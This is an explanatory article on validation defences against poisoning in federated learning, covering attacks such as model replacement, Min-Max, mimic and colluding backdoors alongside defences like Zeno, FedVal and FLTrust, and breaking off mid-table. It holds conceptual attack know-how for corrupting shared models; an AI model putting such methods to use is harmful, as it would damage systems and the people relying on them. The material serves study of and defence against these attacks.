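# Validation in federated learning: clean server data, cross-checking between clients, and collusion

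## How clients can poison a shared model, and what validation checks

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many clients, without gathering the data in one place. Clients may be phones or organisations such as hospitals and banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model's parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates into a new version of the shared, or global, model. Google uses federated learning to predict the next word on its phone keyboard, WeBank uses it to predict credit risk, and more than ten pharmaceutical companies have used it in drug discovery.

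The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check whether an update came from honest training. A malicious client can send any numbers. Researchers call such a client "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for a machine that may behave in any way. Validation is one family of defences, which test the updates, or the model the server builds from them, on data believed to be sound. The server can run these tests if it holds a small clean dataset, or other clients can run them.

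### One round of training

The standard procedure is Federated Averaging (FedAvg), which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Each round works as follows.

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current parameters, w.
2. Each chosen client i starts from w and trains on its own examples, usually for several passes, until it reaches parameters wᵢ of its own.
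3. The client sends the server its update, gᵢ = wᵢ − w.
4. The server averages the updates, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of training examples nᵢ, and adds the result to the global model.

With N for the total number of examples that the chosen clients hold, and α for a step size that the server sets, the last step is

g = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) · gᵢ, and then w ← w + α · g.

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "cross-device" from "cross-silo" systems. A cross-device system has thousands or even billions of phones and other small devices, and the server picks a tiny fraction of them for each round. In a cross-silo system, the clients are up to about a hundred organisations, which all take part in every round.

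Averaging client updates makes a shared model vulnerable because a single client can send a value large enough to reverse the result. Suppose ten clients have equally large datasets, and for one parameter, nine honest clients send +1 and one malicious client sends −19. The mean is (9 − 19) / 10 = −1, so the parameter changes by −1 instead of +1. The median of the ten values is still +1.

The figure of −19 follows from a general result. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that if the server combines updates with any fixed non-zero weights, one client can force the outcome to be any value U. With ten equal weights, that client sends ten times U minus the sum of the other nine updates, which here is −10 − 9 = −19. The proof makes the strong assumption that the attacker can see everyone else's updates, but a cruder version works without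 it. In the "model replacement" attack of *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), a malicious client trains the model it wants and then scales up its update so that it survives the averaging. An attacker that doesn't know the right scaling factor can estimate it by trial.

### What an attacker can aim for

An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack causes the model to make mistakes on inputs the attacker has chosen and work normally on the rest. A backdoor is a targeted attack in which the mistake depends on some feature of the input. For example, a self-driving car's vision system might misread stop signs as speed-limit signs only when they carry a certain sticker.

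An attacker can corrupt the training data on a client, for instance by swapping labels, and then let training run as usual (data poisoning), or it can alter the update itself (model poisoning). Model poisoning includes data poisoning, because a client could directly send any update that training on poisoned data would produce.

Backdoors are especially hard to detect through validation. A backdoor's success rate is the share of inputs with the chosen feature that the model assigns to the attacker's label. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) points out that only the attacker can compute this rate, because only the attacker knows the feature. A successful untargeted attack should lower accuracy on ordinary clean examples, but a well-made backdoor may barely change it.

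A poisoned update doesn't have to be as extreme as −19. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, describes several attacks that stay inside the normal spread. In "A Little Is Enough", the attacker shifts each parameter by a limited number of standard deviations from the honest mean. In the Min-Max attack, the attacker pushes its update as far as possible while keeping its distance from every honest update within the largest distance between any two honest updates.

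### Why comparing updates is not enough

The obvious fix is to replace the mean with a rule that a few extreme values cannot shift much. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two such rules that treat each parameter separately: the median, and the trimmed mean, where the server drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values before averaging. Krum, the rule from Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients and f the number of malicious ones to withstand, and it adopts the single update with the lowest total. All three rules depend on where most of the updates lie, so they need an honest majority. If six of the ten clients in the example send −19, the median is −19. If exactly half the clients are malicious,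 the server cannot tell from the updates which half is honest, so no algorithm can give a meaningful guarantee. Krum's condition is stricter, 2f + 2 < n, which allows three malicious clients out of ten.

Malicious clients can corrupt the result even when most clients are honest. In a toy example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1, and two malicious clients send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which has the wrong sign. Random selection can also remove the honest majority. If a fifth of a large population is malicious and the server draws ten clients at random, at least five of the ten will be malicious in about one round in thirty.

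The larger difficulty is that honest clients differ from one another. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's dataset looks like a random sample from the same source. Federated data are usually non-IID, because a phone holds what its owner types and photographs, and a hospital's records reflect the patients it treats. If only one hospital sees a certain disease, its update will pull the model in a direction no other client supports. That update is hard to distinguish from an attack if the server only measures distances.

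Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give a bare version of the problem. Suppose about half the clients hold the value +1 and about half hold −1. The true mean is close to 0, yet Krum and the median both return +1 or −1, throwing away half the population. They then trained a digit classifier with 20 clients, none of them malicious, on data in which some digits were much rarer than others. When the data were IID, every rule did about as well as plain averaging. When they were not, averaging kept its accuracy of 98.8%, while Krum fell from 98.0% to 89.9% and the coordinate-wise median from 97.7% to 80.4%. The models had learned the two or three commonest digits and ignored the others. So here the defence did the damage, with no attacker present. (One newer rule, which limits how far each update can pull the result without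 discarding any, lost nothing.)

An attacker can exploit the same weakness. In the "mimic" attack, the malicious clients all send copies of one honest client's update, which makes that client's data look more typical than they are. With 5 malicious clients out of 25 and non-IID data, Karimireddy and colleagues measured 37% accuracy for Krum and 64% for the median, against 93% for plain averaging. It is hard to see on what grounds any filter could reject these updates, since each is a copy of a genuine one.

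In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) showed theoretically that under a common model of non-IID data, the tolerable share of malicious clients falls from 1/2 to 1/(2 + B²). B measures how fast the disagreement between honest clients grows with the size of their average gradient (the direction and steepness of the step that training calls for). At B = 1, the limit is 1/3. Karimireddy and colleagues propose "bucketing", in which the server averages updates in small random groups before comparing them, so that the inputs disagree less. However, one malicious client can then spoil a whole group, and *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that with groups of two, the tolerable share can drop from 1/2 to 1/4.

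### Evidence from outside the updates

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, trace these failures to the lack of a "root of trust". Any client could be malicious, so the server has no trusted reference for judging whether an update is suspicious. They also show that an attack tailored to Krum raised a digit classifier's error rate from 0.10 to 0.90.

Validation uses evidence other than the updates themselves. A server with trusted labelled examples can check whether an update makes the model predict them better or worse, however unusual the update is. In principle, if nine out of ten updates were malicious, the server could reject those nine and keep the honest one, which no rule that only compares updates with each other can do. How well this works in practice depends on three design choices.

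The server may run the test on its own small labelled dataset, which is assumed to be free of poisoning. Or it may ask clients to act as validators, who run the test on their private data and report the result. Clients collectively hold far more varied data than a server is likely to collect. But validators can lie, so this approach again requires an honest majority, this time among the clients who report.

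Validation can test a single client's update, the average of a group of updates, or the finished global model. Testing every update requires one evaluation per client per round, but it identifies which client the server should exclude. Testing only the global model takes much less computation, but a bad result shows only that something went wrong in that round.

When an update looks doubtful, the server can reject it or give it less weight. In FLTrust, for example, the weight depends on how closely the direction of a client's update matches that of an update the server has trained itself. If the test covers the global model, the server usually rolls back to the previous version, as in BaFFLe, where validators vote on each new model. Rolling back also discards the honest clients' work from that round. Each response does its own harm when the test is wrong. For example, rejecting an honest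 but unusual client repeats the harm that Krum did above.

In Khan and colleagues' classification of the wider field, most defences process updates on the server before it combines them. These defences assume the server can see each update, which secure aggregation prevents.

### Independent attackers, collusion and Sybils

Malicious clients can do more damage when they collude. If they act independently, their poisoned updates may partly cancel, and some attacks only work with coordination. Blanchard and colleagues show this with a simpler relative of Krum, in which the server picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. It takes two malicious clients to defeat this rule. The first sends an update so extreme that it pulls the average of all updates far from the honest ones. The second sends exactly that average, which has the smallest total squared distance,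 so the server picks it. In a distributed backdoor attack, the colluding clients split the trigger pattern and each trains on only one piece, and the whole pattern later activates the backdoor.

When clients validate the shared model, malicious clients can also collude by reporting a poisoned model as clean to protect a partner's update, or a clean model as poisoned to stall the training.

Sybils are fake clients that one attacker creates and runs, so they collude by nature. They undermine majority rules, because an honest majority of people is no protection if one person can register as a thousand clients. Cao and colleagues' attack model covers both these fake clients and genuine ones that an attacker has taken over. Compromising real phones takes work for each phone, whereas adding fake clients may take little effort where registration is open. A consortium of banks can check who its members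 are, so collusion among real members is probably a more serious worry for it than sybils.

### When the server cannot see the updates

Keeping data on the client does not by itself keep it private, because an update can reveal it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model with at least one parameter for each word in its vocabulary. Such a parameter changes only if the user typed that word, so the non-zero entries of an update show which words the user typed.

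Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates and nothing else about them. Every pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C hold 4, 7 and 2 and do all arithmetic modulo 100 (only the last two digits count). A and B share the mask 30, A and C share 55, and B and C share 21.

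| Client | What it sends | Value modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 30 + 55 | 89 |
| B | 7 − 30 + 21 | 98 |
| C | 2 − 55 − 21 | 26 |

Each masked number looks random on its own, but the three add up to 213, which is 13 modulo 100, the same as 4 + 7 + 2. Real updates are long vectors, and the clients mask every entry. If a phone drops out halfway, its masks no longer cancel. Clients therefore start by splitting the secrets that generate their masks into shares and distributing them, so that enough of the remaining clients can together recover the missing masks. Bonawitz and colleagues report that, with about a thousand users and a million parameters, clients send 1.73 times as much data as they would if they sent the plain vectors. Their analysis assumes that all users follow the protocol honestly. The protocol hides individual updates from a prying server, but it does not stop clients from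 poisoning the model.

A server that sees only masked vectors cannot test any one of them on clean data, measure its length or compare it with another, so a malicious client can put anything behind its mask. The server can still test the sum, meaning the global model, or the sums of smaller groups if it runs the protocol separately in each group.

Further cryptography can restore some checks on single updates. In *RoFL* (2021), each client attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its update stays within a size limit without revealing the update. This blocks the −19 but not a small, careful backdoor. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) is more flexible and supports any check that can be written as a fixed circuit of additions and multiplications. Clients split their updates and proofs into shares and verify one another's under the server's supervision, and the server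 leaves out updates that fail. With 100 clients, a tenth of them malicious, a digit classifier was as accurate as an unpoisoned one, and each round took 2.4 seconds.

According to *ByzSFL* (2025), a later proposal of the same kind, EIFFeL's communication grows with the square of the number of clients, which limits its scale. EIFFeL's check and its parameters also have to be public, which weakens validation because an attacker can test a poisoned update before submitting it and adjust it until it passes.

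## Testing each update on data the server holds

To test an update, the server applies it to a copy of the current model, runs the copy on its clean examples and compares the result with that of the unchanged model.

Most methods measure the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, rather than counting wrong answers. For a classifier, the loss is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability. Loss is more sensitive than a count of wrong answers because an update can greatly lower the probabilities of the correct labels without changing any of the model's answers.

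### Ranking updates by the fall in loss

*Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) builds a complete training method on this test. In it, each client sends a gradient u, which points in the direction where the loss on the client's data rises fastest. The server moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, from w to w − γu, where γ is the learning rate. A round with m clients goes as follows.

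1. The server sends w to the clients and waits until every gradient has arrived.
2. It draws a few clean examples at random and computes the model's average loss on them, f(w).
3. It takes a trial step with each gradient, computes the new loss, and gives the gradient the score f(w) − f(w − γu) − ρ‖u‖².
4. It discards the b gradients with the lowest scores, averages the other m − b, and moves the model by that average.

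The score is the fall in loss minus a penalty on the gradient's size, ρ‖u‖², where ρ is a small constant and ‖u‖² is the sum of the gradient's squared entries. The penalty favors small gradients because a small malicious one does little harm if the server accepts it, and honest gradients can cancel it. The server draws new examples after the gradients arrive, so a malicious client can't test its gradient on them beforehand, whereas it can with EIFFeL's public check. The client may still know what kind of data the examples come from.

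Suppose the current loss is 1.00, ρ is 0.001, and four clients send gradients. A and B are honest, but B has unusual data. C reverses its gradient. D sends a very large gradient that happens to lower the loss on this round's examples.

| Client | Loss after trial step | Fall in loss | ‖u‖² | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.03 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
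| C | 1.12 | −0.12 | 20 | 0.02 | −0.14 |
| D | 0.88 | 0.12 | 150 | 0.15 | −0.03 |

With b = 2, the server averages A and B. Without the penalty, D would have ranked first. The choice of b matters just as much, because the server would include D in the average with b = 1 and discard B's honest update with b = 3.

### What Zeno guarantees

The ranking can withstand a malicious majority. Adding malicious gradients to the list can only push honest ones down, so the k-th best score overall is at least as high as the k-th best honest score. Let q be the number of malicious clients. If b is at least q, every gradient the server keeps scores at least as well as an honest counterpart. Since b can be as large as m − 1, the method in principle tolerates m − 1 malicious clients out of m.

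From this, Xie and colleagues derive a limit on the expected change in the true loss F in one round, where ū is the average of the gradients kept:

E[F(w − γū)] − F(w) ≤ −(γ/2)‖∇F(w)‖² + γV(b − q + 1)(m − q)/(m − b)² + (L + β)γ²G/2

The first term on the right is the progress training makes, which is larger where the true gradient ∇F is larger. The second term is noise, where V is the variance of honest gradients. The third term shrinks with the square of the learning rate. L is an upper bound on the curvature of the loss, β reflects the strength of the size penalty, and G is an upper bound on the size of honest gradients. Over T rounds with a suitably small learning rate, the average squared gradient falls in proportion to 1/√T, as it does without attackers, until it reaches a floor set by the noise term.

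That floor depends heavily on b. With 20 clients, 8 of them malicious, the factor (b − q + 1)(m − q)/(m − b)² is about 0.08 if the server sets b to 8, and about 0.94 if it cautiously sets b to 12. If it sets b below 8, the guarantee no longer applies, because the server then keeps at least one malicious gradient.

Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, found an error in the proof. The loss on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the true loss for any model chosen independently of the sample. But the server uses the sample to choose the gradients, so the new model depends on the sample and will tend to look better on it than it really is. The objection seems right, since the proof averages over possible samples as if the choice of gradients stayed fixed. It also undermines Xie and colleagues' claim that one example per round is enough in theory.

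In experiments, Zeno worked well with very few clean examples. The researchers trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, with 20 clients and four clean examples per round. Zeno did about as well as Krum when 8 clients swapped the labels on their data, and much better than Krum, the median or plain averaging when 12 did. When 12 clients sent reversed gradients, Zeno was the only method that kept training from collapsing. However, Krum and the median are designed for an honest majority, which the tests with 12 attackers lacked, and none of the attacks was tailored to Zeno.

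Testing updates this way is harder when clients' data are non-IID, because the server's sample may not reflect what an unusual client has learned. Xie and colleagues also gave each client a different part of the dataset and found that Zeno still made reasonable progress, but their server had access to the whole dataset. That access is realistic when a coordinator hands out work to volunteers' computers, but a federated learning server normally lacks it.

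### Removing a fixed number of updates

Reject on Negative Impact is a defence for centralised training that drops training examples which make the model worse. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to whole client updates in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. The server picks a rule for combining updates, such as Krum or the trimmed mean. For each client, it then builds one global model with that client's update and one without it, and compares their performance on its clean data.

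Under Error Rate based Rejection (ERR), the server removes the c clients whose inclusion raises the error rate most, where c is an assumed upper limit on the number of malicious clients. Loss Function based Rejection (LFR) does the same with the loss. Union removes every client that either method would remove. The server then combines the remaining updates with its chosen aggregation rule.

Fang and colleagues tested these rules on handwritten digits with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 100 clean examples. The attacker tailors each attack to a particular combination rule to push the global model away from the direction it would otherwise take. The table gives the error rate of the final model.

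| Combination rule | Attack tailored to | No attack | Attack, no rejection | ERR | LFR | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Krum | Krum | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Median | Krum | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

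LFR completely removed the attack's effect on the trimmed mean, but with Krum the error rate stayed at 0.58, four times its normal level. In the last two rows, every form of rejection raised the error rate. Fang and colleagues attribute this to false rejection, since the server may discard honest updates that would have improved the model.

ERR probably does worse than LFR because it is coarse. With 100 examples, the error rate can only change in steps of 0.01, and removing one client in a hundred will often not change it at all. The failure with Krum probably has a different cause. Krum selects a single update, so removing any other update usually leaves the global model unchanged. If the malicious clients collude and send nearly identical updates, removing the selected one may just lead Krum to select another of them. The global models with and without the poisoned update are then almost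 the same, so the update looks harmless. Zeno avoids this problem because it tests each gradient by itself.

### Weighting clients by their results on each class

A single loss figure may not show what an unusual client contributes. If only a few clients have pictures of cats, their models may do slightly worse than average overall and yet be the only ones that recognise cats. *Model Poisoning Defense on Federated Learning* (2020), by a group at the University of Technology Sydney, was an early attempt to deal with such differences between clients. The server tests each client's model on a validation set and accepts updates only from clients that perform well. The group designed one version for clients with very similar data and another for clients with very different data, and reports that both greatly reduced the success of attacks on a chosen class.

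Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, score each client class by class and let the score set its weight. For class k, let Lₖ be the loss of a client's model on clean examples of that class, and L̄ₖ the average of that loss over all the clients in the round. L̄ is the average loss over all classes, and MADₖ (mean absolute deviation) measures how widely the losses for class k typically spread. The client's score is the sum over all classes of

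max(1, (L̄ₖ / L̄)^s₂) · s₁ · (L̄ₖ − Lₖ) / MADₖ + C · s₁

The fraction (L̄ₖ − Lₖ) / MADₖ is positive when the client's loss on class k is below average. The max term gives extra importance to classes on which the models do badly. The final term, C · s₁, is a baseline that gives an average client a positive score. Valadi and colleagues set s₁ and C to 3, and add a similar term for the loss over all classes together. In each round the server tries five values of s₂ and keeps the one that produces the global model with the lowest loss on the clean data. It treats negative scores as zero and weights each update in proportion to its score.

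When the models do no worse than usual on a class, the max term is 1. An average client then gets 9 points, a client whose loss is one typical deviation lower gets 12, and a client whose loss is one typical deviation higher gets 6. If s₂ is 3 and the average loss on the class is 1.5 times the overall average, the max term becomes 1.5³, or about 3.4, and the three clients get about 9, 19 and −1 points. A client that does well on a class where the average loss is high therefore gains a lot of influence. The method also doesn't require guessing how many clients are malicious.

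In one experiment on CIFAR-10, 70% of the clients had no examples of two of the ten classes. With most methods, accuracy on those two classes stayed near zero. LFR raised it somewhat, and FedVal recovered it. On a handwriting dataset with 3,597 authors as clients, accuracy on lowercase letters, the rarest type of character, was 53% with FedVal and 32% with plain averaging.

With 10% of clients malicious, FedVal was the most accurate method on the handwriting data and matched or slightly beat LFR on non-IID CIFAR-10. When 40% were malicious, LFR and Multi-Krum (which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks highest) failed to converge, but FedVal still trained successfully, even when 80% were malicious.

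These comparisons somewhat favour FedVal. For the handwriting data, Valadi and colleagues gave FedVal a validation set with balanced classes, like the test set, but gave LFR one with the same uneven mix of classes as the training data. Some of FedVal's lead may therefore come from better clean data. They also set LFR to remove 40% of the clients in each round. If 40% of all clients are malicious, random selection will often put more malicious clients in a round than LFR removes.

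Valadi and colleagues also report that FedVal and LFR both gave almost full protection against a backdoor, but the attack was easy to catch. Up to a fifth of the clients relabelled their pictures of horses as deer, and the server's clean data included correctly labelled horses. A backdoor that affects only horses with a certain mark would leave the loss on ordinary horses almost unchanged.

Colluding clients can also exploit scoring against the average. One client can send a model so bad that it raises the average loss, which makes its partners' mildly poisoned models look acceptable. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest restricting the loss to a reasonable range for tasks where the model predicts a quantity. They consider the problem mostly irrelevant for classification, because the loss there has an inherent limit. But cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers,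 has no upper limit in principle, so capping the loss seems sensible for classifiers too.

### Recent methods that don't need the number of attackers

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) uses clients' losses to determine how many clients to drop. The server computes the loss of each client's model on clean data it holds, sorts the losses into a low and a high group with a standard clustering method, and averages the models in the low group.

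In their theoretical argument, they assume that the loss on the server's data never differs from the true loss by more than δ, and that the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss on that data. That model's loss on the server's data is no higher than the honest models' average, so its true loss can exceed their average true loss by at most 2δ, however many clients are malicious. This argument covers the choice of a single best model, whereas in the experiments the server averages a group of models.

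With 5 of 10 clients malicious, their digit classifier stayed above 98% accuracy under all three attacks they tried. When the malicious clients swapped labels, accuracy fell to 37% with plain averaging and 50% with Multi-Krum. The new method beat Multi-Krum only against label swapping, and only on two of the three datasets. Multi-Krum did about as well against reversed updates and random noise. They tested only IID data and malicious clients that acted independently, and they did not compare their method with Zeno, LFR or FedVal.

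For the four clients in the Zeno example, the clustering would put the losses 0.88, 0.90 and 0.97 in the low group and 1.12 in the high group. The server would therefore accept D's oversized gradient, because this method doesn't penalize size. Clustering also produces a high group when no client is malicious. This did almost no harm on IID data, but on non-IID data the high group could be honest clients with unusual examples.

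The main method in *Trial and Trust*, called BANT, is closer to Zeno. The server weights each client in proportion to how much its gradient reduces the loss, and blends this with the client's earlier weights so that one bad batch doesn't sharply lower an honest client's weight. It ignores any gradient that raises the loss in the current round, whatever the client's earlier weights. Molodtsov and colleagues tested BANT on detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in heart recordings from five hospitals. The server's clean data was 100 recordings from a public dataset. They scored the models by combining the share of affected patients detected with the share of unaffected patients correctly cleared, where 1 is a perfect score.

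BANT scored between 0.946 and 0.956 under all four attacks in the main comparison. Zeno scored 0.921 without an attack, but only 0.014 when three of the five hospitals swapped labels. The second score is weak evidence against Zeno, because Molodtsov and colleagues had set it to discard only two gradients. The "A Little Is Enough" attack was a fairer test because only two hospitals were malicious, and Zeno still scored 0.010 against BANT's 0.947. Small shifts by colluding clients can apparently get past a ranking that gives every accepted gradient the same weight, at least when the clean data come from another source.

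*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) instead has the server track each client's training loss and flag clients whose loss suddenly jumps or stops changing from one round to the next. On non-IID digit data, this gave much higher accuracy than plain averaging when attackers manipulated the loss. However, a client that trains steadily on mislabelled data might show no such jump, but a test on clean data could still expose it.

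### The cost of testing every update

The server has to run every client's model on every clean example, so the work grows with the number of clients, the number of examples and the size of the model. In experiments with 20 clients, Xie and colleagues ran 21 models (the current one and 20 trial versions) on four examples, or 84 evaluations per round. They compare this with the 190 pairwise distances that Krum computes for 20 clients, as if one evaluation took about as much work as one distance. This probably understates Zeno's work for image models, which use each parameter many times per picture. Still, the server did less work than a single client, which processed 100 examples per round.

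Other designs need more computation. With 100 clients and 100 examples, LFR tests 101 models on every example, which takes 10,100 evaluations, and the server must also combine the updates again for each client it leaves out. With ten clients and 100 examples, FedVal needs 1,000 evaluations for the clients and another 500 to compare the five values of s₂. The server can run these evaluations in parallel. In the hospital experiment, which had only five clients, Molodtsov and colleagues found that rounds took about 12% longer with BANT than with plain training, and 22% longer with Zeno.

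*Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025) warns that the extra computation needed to test each update may become unacceptable when both the model and the number of clients are large, and that clients waste bandwidth uploading models that the server then rejects. It proposes that clients evaluate their own models and attach a zero-knowledge proof of the result.

Testing only the global model takes less computation than testing each update, but it can miss a steady attack. Fang and colleagues considered a server that rolls back when the training error rises unusually. When they attacked in every round, the error kept falling until the model converged, so the server would not have rolled back, even though the error ended higher than it would have without the attack.

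### Why the server must see single updates

All these methods build a separate trial model from each update. Secure aggregation prevents this because it gives the server only the sum of the updates. Testing the sum doesn't show how each update would score, because a good update and a bad one can offset each other.

Secure aggregation also stops the server from acting on a score, even if it had one. In the earlier example of masked sums, clients A and B shared the mask 30, which A added and B subtracted. If the server gave A twice B's weight, the masks would leave 60 − 30 = 30 in the sum and make the result meaningless. A server would therefore need a different protocol to weight clients as FedVal does.

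Differential privacy is easier to combine with testing. Valadi and colleagues used a version that limits the size of each update and adds random noise, so that the update reveals less about the client's data. The server can still run the noisy model on its clean examples, and FedVal remained the most accurate method on the handwriting data in this setup. The researchers did not measure how much privacy this gave the clients, and the server still sees every noisy update.

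## Comparing updates with one the server trains itself

A server that holds clean data can also train on it. In FLTrust, which Cao and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2021, the server trains its own update on about 100 clean examples and weights each client's update by comparing the two.

### How FLTrust combines the updates

Call the server's update g₀ and client i's update gᵢ. A round goes as follows.

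1. While the clients train as usual, the server trains for the same number of steps on its clean data to get g₀.
2. The server computes the cosine similarity of the two updates, cᵢ = ⟨gᵢ, g₀⟩ / (‖gᵢ‖ · ‖g₀‖). Here ⟨gᵢ, g₀⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖g‖ is the length of g. The result is 1 if the updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
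3. It replaces negative values with zero to get a trust score, TSᵢ = max(0, cᵢ).
4. It stretches or shrinks every client's update to the length of its own, ḡᵢ = (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ.
5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores, and updates the global model with the result as in FedAvg:

g = Σᵢ TSᵢ · ḡᵢ / Σᵢ TSᵢ.

The server's own update determines the scores and the lengths but is not part of the average. The formula is undefined if every score is zero. In that case, the version of FLTrust in *Federated Art Chase* (2026), a study of attacks on federated fine-tuning, has the server apply g₀. The average also no longer weights clients by how many examples they hold, so a malicious client gains nothing by claiming a large dataset.

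The trust score is closely related to the loss tests of the previous section. If the server trains for a single step, g₀ points in the direction in which the loss on the clean data falls fastest, so a small step along a client's update gᵢ reduces that loss by an amount roughly proportional to ⟨gᵢ, g₀⟩. FLTrust therefore measures nearly the same thing as Zeno, but divides out the length of the update. It also needs less computation, since the server trains one model and computes one cosine per client instead of running every client's model on the clean examples.

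### What a reference direction cannot show

Suppose a model has only two parameters, the server's update is (1, 0), and three clients send updates.

| Client | Update | Length | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| 2 | (−10, 0) | 10 | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (3, −4) | 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.8) |

A plain average would be about (−2.07, −1.13), which moves the first parameter the wrong way. FLTrust gives client 2 no weight and shortens client 3's update to a fifth of its length. The scores add up to 1.4, so the first coordinate of the result is (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6) / 1.4, or about 0.71. The second is (0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8) / 1.4, or 0.

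If client 1 is honest and client 3 is malicious, client 3 has cancelled client 1's entire contribution to the second parameter. The server can't detect this because its own update is zero in that coordinate. Client 3 could equally be honest but have data unlike the server's. Collusion can do more damage. If one attacker controlled three clients like client 3, the result would be about (0.66, −0.37), and the second parameter would move in the attacker's direction.

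A loss test on the same clean examples would have much the same blind spot, since small changes to the second parameter barely affect the loss on those examples. In a real model, the server compares updates with a single direction in a space of many thousands of dimensions or more, and most of an update can be at right angles to that direction.

FLTrust does ensure that the combined update is never longer than g₀ and always has a positive component in the server's direction, as long as at least one score is positive. That component is ‖g₀‖ · Σ TSᵢ² / Σ TSᵢ, which is the 0.71 in the example. It can be very small if all the scores are small.

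### The convergence theorem

Cao and colleagues also give a theoretical guarantee under several assumptions. The expected loss F must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least μ in every direction and so has a single lowest point, w\*. Its curvature must also be at most L, as in Zeno's guarantee. Very large random errors in the gradients must be rare. The clients' data must be IID, the server's data must come from the same distribution, and each client must take one training step per round.

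The theorem then states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for any number of malicious clients, the model wᵗ after t rounds satisfies

‖wᵗ − w\*‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)ᵗ ‖w⁰ − w\*‖ + 12αΔ₁/ρ,

where ρ = 1 − (√(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 24αΔ₂ + 2αL) and Δ₁ = σ₁ √(2/|D₀|) √(d log 6 + log(3/δ)). Here α is the learning rate, |D₀| the number of clean examples and d the number of parameters. σ₁ measures the noise in the gradients, and Δ₂ is a second sampling error that also shrinks as |D₀| grows. If 1 − ρ lies between −1 and 1, the first term fades and the second remains as a permanent error.

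The number of malicious clients does not appear in the bound because the proof does not rely on honest clients. Whatever the clients send, clipping and rescaling keep the combined update no longer than g₀ and at an angle of less than 90 degrees to it. The proof uses these two facts and the distance between g₀ and the true gradient to bound the damage.

However, those facts are too weak to prove convergence. The proof sets α to μ/(2L²), which makes the term 2αL equal to μ/L. If μ is half of L, for example, the square root is 0.97 and 2αL is 0.5, so 1 − ρ is at least 1.47 and the bound grows in every round. The bound grows for every possible value of μ/L, and no other learning rate fixes the argument. Tighter algebra alone would not fix it either, because if every client were malicious, all the accepted updates could be almost at right angles to g₀, and the model would take full-length steps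 sideways with hardly any progress. FLTrust therefore needs some honest clients, but the theorem does not establish how many.

Even if the proof were sound, the permanent error would be of little use for understanding neural networks. It grows with √(d/|D₀|), where d is the number of parameters and |D₀| is the number of clean examples. The digit classifier in the experiments has more than 100,000 parameters, so with 100 clean examples the square root is over 30. Reducing it to 1 would take more than 100,000 examples, but the digit dataset has only 60,000 for training. Also, a neural network's loss isn't strongly convex, and federated data are usually non-IID.

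### Results with a fifth of the clients malicious

The case for FLTrust therefore depends on experiments. Cao and colleagues used six datasets: two versions of a handwritten-digit dataset (one IID, one non-IID), clothing images (Fashion-MNIST), CIFAR-10, smartphone movement data from 30 people, and tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer. By default, 20% of the clients were malicious, and the server had 100 clean examples that matched the distribution of the overall data. The attacker knew every client's data and updates.

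One of the attacks was adaptive. In each round, the attacker searched for malicious updates that would push FLTrust's result as far as possible from its normal direction. The table gives the error rates of the final models.

| Dataset | FedAvg, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, adaptive attack | Median, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, IID | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Digits, non-IID | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
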